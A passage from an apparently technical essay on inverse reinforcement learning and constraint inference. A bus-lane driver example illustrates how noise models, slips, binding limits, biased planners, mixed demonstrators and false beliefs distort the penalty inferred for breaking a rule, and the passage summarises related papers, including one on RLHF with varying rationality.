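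| 11% | 0.04 (0.15) | 64 | 10 upwards |

The driver with the 60% rate has a penalty of about 4.5 minutes, so the violations that saved 5 minutes were deliberate trade-offs and those that saved 2 minutes were errors. For the driver with the 40% rate, both kinds were errors.

The estimate of 64 minutes is hard to believe. It comes with a β of about 0.035, and at that value the driver would also choose badly when no rule is involved. Given two legal streets, one of them 10 minutes slower, this driver would take the slower one 41% of the time. A slip model explains the data more naturally. If the driver chooses at random on 21% of trips and w is any value above 5 minutes, the violation rate is 10.5% at both savings. The data are only about 3% less probable under this model than under the best Boltzmann fit.

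Deliberate trade-offs become more common as the gain rises, while pure slips don't. A program can therefore test for pure slips by checking whether the violation rate rises with the gain. With 100 trips at each saving, a rise from 10% to 40% is easy to distinguish from no rise, but a rise from 10% to 20% is borderline.

A driver may make both slips and Boltzmann errors, so λ, β and w are all unknown. Violation rates of 10% and 40% then give a w of 5.7 minutes if λ = 0, 5.6 if λ = 0.1 and 5.3 if λ = 0.19. The slip rate has little effect on the estimate of w here because one of the savings is close to w. To estimate λ as well, the program needs the violation rate at a third saving. If the lane saved 8 minutes, the predicted violation rate would be 80%, 84% or 89% for those three slip rates, respectively.

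### When the test misleads

Violations that vary with the stakes aren't necessarily deliberate, because Boltzmann errors vary with the stakes too. The driver with violation rates of 10% and 40% could have a fixed penalty of 5.7 minutes and make errors more often when the resulting loss is smaller. Or they could make no errors and have a penalty that varies between trips, falling below 2 minutes on 10% of them and below 5 minutes on 40%.

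Economists usually interpret a rule violation as a deliberate trade-off. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economic and machine-learning methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. The economic models assume that people choose optimally, which makes every violation deliberate. They also assume that people's choices look random only because the observer sees less than they do.

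The savings may also vary with the driver's attention, because heavy traffic can both make the lane more attractive and distract the driver. If distraction alone raises the violation rate from 10% to 40%, the program will still infer a penalty of 5.7 minutes, even for a driver who would give up hours to keep the rule.

The penalty w is also hard to infer if the savings never come close to it. Suppose the driver breaks the rule on 1% of trips that save 2 minutes and on 2% of trips that save 5, and the program has enough trips to know these rates exactly. The Boltzmann model gives a penalty of about 22 minutes. If the random part of each choice follows a normal distribution instead, the penalty is about 28 minutes. If 1.9% of choices are slips and the rest follow the Boltzmann model, it is about 9 minutes. Ignoring slips made the estimated penalty too small when β was fixed, but here it makes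 the estimate too large, because slips weaken the driver's response to the time saved and so lower the estimate of β.

Sometimes extrapolation is the only option. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate what buyers would do at other rates. A program could use the same approach to predict what a driver would do to save 20 minutes, but the prediction would depend heavily on the assumed noise model.

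Drivers can also avoid situations where they would be tempted to break the rule. Suppose the lane would save 5 minutes on each of 100 days, and a driver would use it on 40 of them if she drove every day. On 30 of those 40 days, she anticipates the temptation and takes the train. The program records 70 car trips with 10 violations, a rate of 14%. Combined with a 10% rate when the lane saves 2 minutes, this leads the program to estimate a penalty of 18 minutes instead of 5.7.

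The program could treat taking the train as another choice, but the standard models explain that choice badly. In the maximum causal entropy model, an extra option always makes a situation more valuable, so a driver would never give anything up to avoid one.

If she always avoids the lane when it would save more than 5 minutes, her driving reveals nothing about those occasions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined for events that never occur. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles this kind of ambiguity by defining the set of all cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour, instead of picking one.

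### Evidence from the path

The rest of a driver's route helps show whether a violation was deliberate. A driver who goes out of the way to reach the bus lane probably planned the violation, while one who enters the lane and leaves immediately more likely did so by mistake.

Suppose a driver turns at random at 10% of junctions and otherwise goes the intended way. A driver who means to use the lane enters it with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't enters with probability 0.05, so entering is 19 times as likely for the driver who means to. If the driver first has to turn off the direct route to reach the lane, an accidental violation requires two wrong turns, and the ratio rises to 361. This assumes the two slips are independent, but a driver who absent-mindedly follows the car in front could make both turns in one lapse.

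If a driver leaves the lane at the first opportunity, the exit cancels the evidence from the entry. Either explanation requires one wrong turn, on leaving if the driver meant to use the lane and on entering if not. The program's estimate therefore returns to what it was before the trip. For a driver with many earlier legal trips, that estimate will usually imply that the entry was a slip.

The Boltzmann models lead to a similar conclusion. In the earlier four-block lane example, if the driver stays to the end, the probability that the penalty is below 2 minutes is 0.67 under the path model and 0.77 under the step-by-step model. If the driver leaves after the first block, these probabilities fall to 0.15 and 0.23, close to the program's pre-trip probability of 0.20.

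These figures depend on each block having its own share of the penalty. A driver who feels the whole penalty on entering has nothing to gain by leaving early, even after entering the lane by mistake. The driver may also have left for a new reason, such as a camera further along.

A method that records only whether each trip included a violation can't use this evidence. The path model can use an early exit, because leaving early changes the total value of the route. It can make little use of a detour, because taking a minute to reach the lane and then saving 3 minutes looks much like saving 2 minutes directly. A step-by-step model can use the detour as evidence because it treats the turn towards the lane as a separate choice. A program can recognise a lapse that lasts several blocks as a single lapse only if its model lets distraction or intention carry over from one step to the next.

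### What stays hidden when β is known

Even if the program has the exact value of β and the driver follows the Boltzmann model, the choices don't fully determine the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the options. Adding the same amount to every option's value leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the program needs a convention to pick one reward. In the bus lane example, the convention is to set the value of the legal route to 0.

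Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only two kinds of change to the reward, alone or together, leave Boltzmann behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds an amount to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

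For example, a driver might feel 6 minutes' worth of guilt on entering the lane, or 2 minutes' worth on entering and 4 on leaving. If every trip ends outside the lane, these two rewards produce the same choices (ignoring discounting). But if the driver's new office is on the lane, the trip ends before the driver leaves it, and the driver feels 6 minutes' worth of guilt under one reward and 2 under the other.

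Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the remaining rewards give the same ranking of policies. If the environment changes even slightly, the remaining rewards can differ as much as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

Watching the same driver in different environments can remove most of the ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates a theorem on how large the ambiguity is in one environment. For any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, and any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward produces those values and makes that behaviour optimal for an agent that also values variety in its actions. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that demonstrations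 from two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. In the example, a few trips to the office on the lane would show when the driver feels the guilt.

Constraint inference avoids much of this problem because it assumes the nominal reward is known and, as Liu and colleagues describe, looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

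An outside limit on violations introduces another ambiguity. Suppose a driver's employer allows her to use the lane on at most 10 trips in 100. With β = 1 and a saving of 2 minutes, a driver with w = 0 would use it on 88% of trips without the limit, but the limit holds her to 10%. A program that accounts for the limit can infer only that she would have used the lane at least that often, so w is at most 4.2 minutes. If the program doesn't account for the limit, it will infer a penalty of exactly 4.2 minutes.

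In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that this happens whenever such a limit binds. In one example, an agent prefers one action to another by 2 units of reward but may choose it at most 75% of the time. A program that ignores the limit infers a preference of 1.1 units. If the program accounts for the limit, any preference above 1.1 also fits the agent's choices.

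As with the budgets described earlier, a binding limit looks like a penalty in the data until the limit changes. If the employer allows 50 trips in 100, the driver with w = 0 will use the lane on half her trips, while one with w = 4.2 will stay at 10%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition under which a program can recover the reward exactly. Roughly, no combination of the features in the reward may match potential shaping or the quantity that the limit restricts. The bus lane example fails this condition because w penalizes lane use and the limit restricts it.

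### A competent driver or a biased one

These results all assume that the program has a correct model of how a driver's values lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, so it includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the observed behaviour. Like Christiano, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program has complete data on the person's behaviour.

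Two hypothetical drivers use the lane whenever it saves more than 3 minutes, so their choices match at every saving. One has a penalty of 3 minutes and chooses perfectly. The other has a penalty of 12 minutes but feels only a quarter of it while driving. When the lane saves 5 minutes, using it leaves the competent driver 2 minutes better off and the biased driver 7 minutes worse off. If both also make Boltzmann errors with the same β, the two-point estimate of the penalty is 3 minutes for both.

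Stranger explanations also fit these choices. A driver might have no preferences and use the lane out of habit whenever it saves at least 3 minutes. Another might dislike saving time, enjoy breaking the rule as much as he enjoys 3 minutes of delay, and always choose the option he likes less.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is consistent with any behaviour, given some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour). The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. A program that acts on one of these rewards therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

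When theories fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, so describing the behaviour takes hardly more code than describing the simplest pair. A few more lines turn that description into an explanation in which the driver has no values and follows a fixed habit, so this explanation is also close to the minimum length. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity barely helps distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

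Choosing the simpler description also favours the competent driver over the biased one, even if the driver is in fact biased, because a competent driver takes one number to describe rather than two.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude the most extreme pairs, but they expect that other degenerate pairs could split the complexity in whatever proportion was required.

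The weaker part of their case is their conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the simplest one. They argue that a sensible explanation must include many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour.

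But human behaviour is complex, so a sensible explanation of it could be long and still be the shortest available. That might well be true if brains do compute choices from something like a reward. The argument also seems too strong, since one could use it to say that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, where a "law" that merely lists everything that happens fits the evidence as well as a real one. The reversed reward is still a problem because it makes the explanation only slightly longer, and such small differences can depend on the programming language used to write the explanation.

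In practice, a program needs a further assumption. Assuming that the driver wants to save time rules out the possibilities that the driver values nothing or dislikes saving time, but it doesn't establish whether the penalty is 3 minutes or 12.

If the noise model is fixed, the answer is 3 minutes, but this assumes that the driver feels the full penalty when choosing. Kim and colleagues' method instead relies on the declared limit on each demonstrator's average loss. They also analyse a maximum entropy method that fixes each demonstrator's β, which can be set from that limit, before fitting the reward. Both methods require someone to judge the demonstrators' competence before the program infers what they want.

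A program might instead look at choices the driver makes at other times. If the driver sets a navigation app the evening before to avoid bus lanes, and accepts delays of up to 12 minutes, the larger penalty looks right. This conclusion depends on the driver being less biased in the evening than at the wheel. A driver who overrates rules in the evening and judges them correctly at the wheel would make the same choices.

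Estimating a person's mistakes from tasks with a known reward, as in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, could also help if the person makes the same kinds of mistakes when the reward is unknown. But Skalse and Abate report that an early attempt to learn the whole planner separately from the reward ran into significant practical difficulties.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a program to make such judgments too.

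They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a choice. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one, and a human brain has no such labels.

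## Estimating noise and penalties together

Observing the driver's choices at two different savings let us calculate both β and w. That calculation is a simple case of a technique economists use to value things nobody sells, such as a quiet street or a clean beach.

### The penalty as a ratio

The program writes the log-odds of a violation as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = bΔ − c,

where b is the weight of a minute saved and c the weight of a violation. From the saving and the choice on each trip, it finds the b and c that make the choices most probable, and reports w = c/b.

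Suppose the driver uses the lane on 10 of 100 trips when it saves 2 minutes, 40 of 100 when it saves 5, and 80 of 100 when it saves 8. The best fit is b = 0.60 and c = 3.4, so the penalty w = c/b is 5.7 minutes. If the program measures savings in seconds, b falls to 0.01 and c stays at 3.4, so w is 341 seconds, the same penalty. The MESC-IRL estimate, by contrast, changed with the unit.

A wrong noise level drops out too, because halving β halves both b and c and leaves the ratio at 5.7.

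Economists usually divide by the weight of a price and call the result willingness to pay, though here the unit is minutes rather than money. Economists can also write the model as b(Δ − w) and estimate w directly, which they call working in willingness-to-pay space, as opposed to preference space. Teaching slides by the Choice Modelling Academy (2025) show that the two forms are mathematically equivalent when everyone has the same coefficients. When people differ, the two forms usually give different answers.

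Suppose two drivers both have a penalty of 6 minutes, but one is careless, with b = 0.5 and c = 3, and the other is careful, with b = 2 and c = 12. A program that works in preference space and lets b and c vary independently between drivers also assigns probability to drivers with b = 0.5 and c = 12, whose penalty is 24 minutes, and to drivers with b = 2 and c = 3, whose penalty is 1.5 minutes, so it represents a difference in noise as a difference in values. Scarpa, Thiene and Train (2008) warn of this confusion in *Utility in Willingness to Pay Space* and recommend estimating willingness to pay directly.

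Small values of b can also produce very large penalties. Suppose c is 6 for everyone and b follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice because it keeps b positive. If b has a median of 1 and ln b has a standard deviation of 1, one driver in a hundred has a penalty of more than an hour, only because their b is close to zero.

Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, note that any distribution in one form has an equivalent in the other. But in practice researchers pick convenient distributions, and a convenient distribution for b and c implies an inconvenient one for w. In their comparison, the preference-space models fitted the data better but gave less reasonable distributions of willingness to pay. When Scarpa and colleagues compared the two forms on people's choices between sites in the Alps, willingness-to-pay space gave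 fewer extreme values and also fitted better. So neither form consistently fits better, but both comparisons support using willingness-to-pay space when the goal is to estimate the penalty.

Neither form corrects for assuming the wrong type of noise. The program fits a straight line to the log-odds and takes w to be the saving at which the line crosses zero. If the true curve isn't straight, the crossing point can be wrong. Consider a driver with w = 6 and β = 1 who chooses at random on 10% of trips. Savings of 2 and 4 minutes give an estimate of 7.5 for w. Savings of 5 and 7 minutes give exactly 6, because symmetric random choices pull the violation rate towards one half from both sides and leave the crossing where it was. If a distracted driver instead always stays on the usual legal road, the slips aren't symmetric, and the same two savings give 6.3.

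### Fixing the size of the whole reward

The ratio works because minutes are already known to count toward the reward. When no part of the reward is known, the program needs another way to set the scale. Virk and colleagues' method for competitive games, described earlier, assumes that the reward's overall size is known.

The program takes a list of the actions that two players chose in a zero-sum game. It counts how often each player chose each action and takes the logarithms of the ratios between those counts. Least squares then gives the reward weights divided by the temperature (1/β). The program rescales this result so that the weights have their assumed size, and the scaling factor is the temperature.

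In one test, each player had ten actions, the reward had five weights with an overall size of 1, and the true temperature was 2. With 10,000 observations, the joint method had an average error in the weights of 0.124. A standard method had an error of 0.503 with the temperature set to 1 and 1.045 with it set to 4. Those two errors are almost entirely errors of scale, because even with perfect data, halving the temperature gives a reward of size 1 an error of 0.5, and doubling it gives an error of 1. With the correct temperature, the standard method had an error of 0.140, slightly worse than the joint method, but the joint method was given the true size of the reward.

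In the bus lane example, fixing the value of a minute is easier to justify than fixing the size of the whole reward, because we would need to know something about the penalty already to know that size.

The method also requires every action to have some minimum probability, since the logarithm of a zero count is undefined. It would fail for a driver with no violations, for whom the Boltzmann formula also gives no finite estimate.

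### Sampling constraints and penalties

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) uses the Bayesian approach to constraints mentioned earlier, in a method called Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL). According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL assigns probabilities to both the constraints and the penalty for violating them. BICRL doesn't estimate the noise level, so the designer has to supply β.

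There are too many combinations of constraints to check them all, so the program samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a guess, proposes a small change and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be after the change. Assuming a flat prior, it accepts the change if the demonstrations would be more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. After many steps, the share of time spent at each guess approximates that guess's probability.

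For example, suppose the program assumes β = 1, the data show 10 violations in 100 trips at a saving of 2 minutes, and the current estimate of the penalty is 4 minutes. The program would accept a move to 5 minutes with probability 0.11. It would practically never accept a move to "no rule", because 90 legal trips would then be almost impossible. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a later method that learns from rankings of demonstrations. Each step changes either one yes-or-no constraint or one penalty weight, so different rules can differ in severity.

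Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. They also say it can learn from suboptimal demonstrations, which is possible because the penalty is finite. At β = 1, a penalty of 6.6 minutes fits one violation in 100 trips well. BICRL can also learn from fragments of trajectories, so a camera that records only the turn into the lane would be enough.

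A method can tolerate suboptimal demonstrations without identifying which violations were errors. If β is fixed at the wrong value, BICRL's penalty estimate has the same bias as any other Boltzmann estimate with that β, and more careful sampling does not remove it.

One could also treat β as unknown, but if every trip offers the same saving, the result misleadingly suggests that the trips are evidence for a low β. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 5 beforehand, and all penalties from 0 to 20 minutes are equally likely. After the 10 violations in 100 trips, the probabilities of these β values are about 63%, 31% and 6%, and the average penalty is 5.5 minutes. Each β has a penalty that explains the trips equally well. A low β becomes more probable only because a wider range of penalties explains them almost as well as the best one, and the size of this effect depends on the prior.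 If the savings vary, the trips do provide evidence about β, and the prior matters less.

### Drivers who differ in accuracy and precision

Data from many drivers raise a further difficulty because some drivers are more careful than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, a method that gives each demonstrator a bias and a precision. The bias is the difference between the reward the demonstrator pursues and a true reward that everyone shares. The precision is the demonstrator's own β.

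The input is a set of demonstrations with a label for who gave each one. For the bus lane with a known value of time, driver i's log-odds of a violation would be

βᵢ(Δ − w − eᵢ),

where w is the shared penalty and eᵢ is the driver's bias. The likelihood is the product over all drivers and trips. The program improves it in rounds. It adjusts the shared reward to match a weighted average of everyone's behaviour, in which precise demonstrators count for more. It adjusts each bias to match that person's behaviour alone. And it lowers a person's precision when the modelled person would earn more, by their own reward, than the real one did.

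Whether violations change the estimate of the bias or of the precision depends on how the violation rate changes with the saving. The table gives original calculations for three drivers, each with the same number of trips at every saving.

| Driver | Violation rate at 2 and 5 minutes | Precision | Own penalty (w + eᵢ) | Bias (eᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10%, 40% | 0.60 | 5.7 | +2.2 |
| Ben | 60%, 90% | 0.60 | 1.3 | −2.2 |
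| Carl | 45%, 55% | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0 |

Ben breaks the rule often but responds strongly to the time saved, so bias explains his violations. Carl hardly responds to the time saved, so low precision explains his. If every trip saved 2 minutes, Anna's record would fit either a large bias with moderate precision or no bias with high precision. Ben's record would still require a bias, because low precision alone can't produce a violation rate above one half when the shared penalty exceeds the saving.

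The shared penalty of 3.5 minutes in the table is a convention, because adding a minute to w and subtracting a minute from every bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several that maximise the likelihood, and that the program could even learn a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each person. They discourage this by penalising large biases. In the bus lane example, penalising the squares of the biases makes w the average of the drivers' own penalties.

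IRLEED then treats Ben's low penalty as a mistake about the true reward. Taking the lane to save 2 minutes is a deliberate trade-off by Ben's own valuation of 1.3 minutes, but an error by the shared valuation of 3.5. A shared valuation makes sense for a game with a fixed score, where someone who pursues a different score is playing badly. It makes less sense for rules, since Ben may actually care less about breaking them than Anna does.

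Beliaev and Pedarsani tested the method on grids, with five simulated demonstrators giving 40 trajectories each. Across 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, it earned 30.3% more reward on average than maximum entropy learning that pooled all the demonstrators' trajectories. The gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased. In a simulated moon landing with biased and imprecise demonstrators, the method achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, while the same algorithm without the model of demonstrators achieved 0.68 times that score. On two Atari games, with a mixture of simulated and human play, the improvement was 17%.

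The demonstrators in the grid experiments followed IRLEED's own formula, with biases that averaged zero. If all drivers felt too little guilt while driving, their average would contain the same error, and IRLEED would include it in the estimate of the shared penalty. Outside the grid experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani measured only performance, and they don't guarantee that IRLEED infers a better reward than ordinary methods do.

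### Several drivers mistaken for one

If the program isn't told who made each trip, differences between drivers can look like noise in one driver. Suppose two drivers each make half the trips, one with a penalty of 1 minute and the other with a penalty of 8, and both choose carefully, with β = 2. When the lane saves 2 minutes, the first driver uses it on 88% of trips and the second almost never does, so the combined rate is 44%. When it saves 5 minutes, the combined rate is 50%. Fitting a single driver to these rates gives a penalty of 4.9 minutes and a β of only 0.08.

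It also mislabels the violations. Nearly all the violations that saved 2 minutes were deliberate trade-offs by the driver with a 1-minute penalty, but with a penalty of 4.9 minutes, they would all count as errors.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, address a related case. Their method, MOCI, assumes that demonstrators share a set of hard constraints but have different preferences. The inputs are unlabelled trajectories and K, the number of types of demonstrator. Each type k has a share πₖ of the trajectories and its own reward weights, and the probability of a trajectory is

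P(τ) = Σₖ πₖ exp(Rₖ(τ)) · 1_C(τ) / Zₖ(C),

which is Scobee and Sastry's formula averaged over types. The program first calculates how probable it is that each trajectory came from each type. It then refits each type's preferences, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong to it, and adds constraints one at a time as long as they raise the likelihood enough. It repeats these steps several times.

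On a small grid, one type of agent liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten trajectories of each type, MOCI recovered the main preferences of both and found the water cells. It also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because no agent had visited them.

Shah and colleagues then ran the same procedure with K = 1, which assumes that all demonstrators share one set of preferences. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.73 with one type and −203.70 with two, a tiny difference that they report as statistically significant. The F1 score for forbidden cells, which combines false alarms and misses, rose from 0.891 to 0.907. A model with a single noisy demonstrator therefore fit the mixed data almost as well as one with the two real types, so fit alone would give little evidence of a mixture.

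The one-type version had a mean squared error of 0.027 on the constraints, about the same as MOCI's error in a separate comparison, where two older methods had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. Separating types therefore probably contributes little to MOCI's advantage over those methods.

MOCI can't separate drivers by their penalties, because it allows constraints only on states that no demonstrator visited. Shah and colleagues say that it doesn't handle rules that people occasionally break, such as speed limits. One could replace the ban with a different finite penalty for each type of driver, but each trajectory would still need to contain more than one choice. If each record contains a single trip at a single saving, one type of driver and a mix of two types can produce the same 44% violation rate. A week of trips by the same person would usually distinguish the two cases, because five violations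 in a row at a saving of 2 minutes are very unlikely from someone with a penalty of 8.

### When a low β means a missing feature

The figures for the two drivers could also describe one driver on two kinds of day. Suppose her penalty is 8 minutes when the police patrol the lane and 1 minute when they don't, and the program has no information about patrols. It again infers a penalty of 4.9 minutes and a β of 0.08. She is responding carefully to the patrols, but because the model leaves them out, her choices look almost random.

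*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes treating a low β as a warning of this. In its main example, a person pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table. The robot considers several objectives the person might have, but none involves the distance to the table. None of these objectives makes the push probable, so the robot infers a low β for each one.

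The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the objective θ and β. After each demonstration or correction u, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

P(θ, β | u) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · P(θ, β),

where P(u | θ, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the person's input. When β is low, the robot learns little about the objective from that input. This is better than becoming confident in whichever wrong objective happens to fit least badly. Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations and corrections with a robot arm, in both case studies and a user study. They note that the experiments covered only motion planning with a few possible objectives.

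A low β can result from a careless driver or from a feature missing from the model. As before, her choices between two legal streets could help distinguish these explanations. With a β of 0.08, she would take the slower street on 31% of trips even if it took 10 minutes longer. If she almost never takes it, she isn't careless about time in general, and the program should look for a missing feature of the lane. Once it has data on patrols, it can fit penalties of 1 and 8 minutes with a β of 2.

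Some missing features leave β high, such as potholes that are always there and so just add to w. Bobu and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a robot may explain an input fairly well with the objectives it has and mistake the rest for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the set of possible objectives grows, and think only much more human input will reveal it.

The opposite mistake is to keep adding features until no noise is left. Given enough details about each trip, a program can always find a penalty that makes every violation worthwhile, just as it could when the penalty varied freely from day to day. So if adding a feature raises β on the trips used for fitting, that is only weak evidence that the feature matters. The feature should also help predict the driver's choices on new trips.

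### A separate β for each choice

The noise can also vary from choice to choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The usual likelihood is a Boltzmann model with the same β for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead lower β when a choice appears to reflect a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information.

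They don't estimate β from the choices. A second language model acts as a judge and gives the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is the value of D at which β is one half and k controls how sharply β falls around it. Horter and colleagues choose both on separate validation data. They also use 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to find the kinds that the judge gets consistently backwards, and reverse its verdicts on those.

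The test used questions designed to provoke such biases, with simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger data set, a model trained with the varying β answered correctly 67.6% of the time. Models trained with a fixed β did so about 1.7% of the time, whatever the value of β, and the model without this training did so 42.4% of the time.

A fixed β could not have worked on this data. Changing β changes the size of the inferred difference between two answers but not which one ranks higher, just as a wrong β never moves the inferred penalty to the other side of Δ. If people choose the biased answer three times out of four, it ranks higher at every positive β. If each answer has its own β, the correct answer ranks higher when its β is more than three times that of the biased answer, because one correct choice then outweighs three biased ones.

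The improvement therefore depends on how accurate the judge is. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

Applying the same approach to traffic shows how the judge can affect the inferred penalty. Suppose a driver uses the lane on 90 of 100 trips to save 2 minutes. The judge considers these violations impulsive, so the program gives them a β of 0.05 and the legal trips a β of 1. It then infers a penalty of about 3.2 minutes, which is more than the time saved, so all 90 violations count as errors. This may be right if the driver really is impulsive, but otherwise the program has replaced the driver's view of the rule with the judge's.

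Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but defend the method by saying that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have repeatedly found people to be less rational. They also made β depend on the answer chosen as well as the question, so that the choice of a person who avoids a trap still counts fully. But because each route in the bus lane example then has its own β, the program's probabilities for the two routes add up to about 1.25 at the inferred penalty instead of 1. The varying β therefore weights evidence and no longer models how often the driver errs. A β that depended only on the circumstances of the trip, such as heavy rain or a late start, would keep the probabilities consistent. The program could estimate it from the driver's own choices if the savings varied within each set of circumstances.

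## Modelling why the demonstrator went wrong

A noise model describes how often the demonstrator errs, but not why. Some methods replace it, at least partly, with a model of a specific cause, such as a false belief, a temptation or a plan that didn't look far enough ahead. Each cause produces a different pattern of violations and, if the program ignores it, distorts the inferred penalty differently.

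Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model false beliefs and temptation together. They describe an agent by its beliefs about the world, the value it puts on each outcome, whether it is prone to temptation, how steeply it discounts the future and how noisy its choices are. The program assigns a probability to every combination of these, using Bayes' rule:

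P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ),

where θ stands for the whole combination. Ordinary Boltzmann noise is still part of the model, but it only has to explain whatever the other causes can't.

### False beliefs

Suppose a driver with w = 6 and β = 1 thinks there is an even chance that cars are allowed in the bus lane at this hour. If she minds using the lane only when it is against the rules, her expected penalty is 3 minutes. When the lane saves 2 minutes, she uses it on 27% of trips, compared with 2% if she were sure cars were banned. A program that assumes she knows the rule will infer w = 3. Observing trips with other time savings won't correct this, because a penalty of 3 minutes fits her choices at every saving.

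Doubt about the rule always lowers the inferred penalty, but mistaken beliefs about time can raise or lower it. The estimate is 3 minutes too low if the demonstrator overestimates the time the lane saves by 3 minutes, and 3 minutes too high if she underestimates it by the same amount.

Evans and colleagues give an example in which an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a closed noodle shop. The agent may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. If it strongly believed the shop was open, the route is best explained by a strong preference for noodles. Otherwise, the route isn't evidence of how much it values noodles. So the program can infer which beliefs go with which preferences, but often not which pair is right.

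Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty in economics. With ten states and two actions, behaviour supplies 10 independent numbers, but the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about what each action leads to amount to 211 unknowns. Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption rules out by definition the driver who is wrong about the lane. Methods that learn from recorded transitions without modelling the environment implicitly rely on the same assumption.

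The alternative is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took a server's reward to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers placed some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, then inferred what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain the servers' suboptimal play.

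Something similar could work for the bus lane if it is open to everyone on Sundays. The penalty is then zero, so the driver's Sunday choices show what she thinks the lane is worth. Suppose she is indifferent on Sundays when the lane is actually 3 minutes slower than the ordinary road, and indifferent on weekdays when it is 3 minutes faster. Her weekday penalty is the difference, 6 minutes. The subtraction also cancels out the stress of merging and anything else that is the same on both days, but it fails if her beliefs about traffic are different on Sundays.

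Another test is to tell her the rule. If she keeps using the lane, a low penalty is a better explanation than ignorance.

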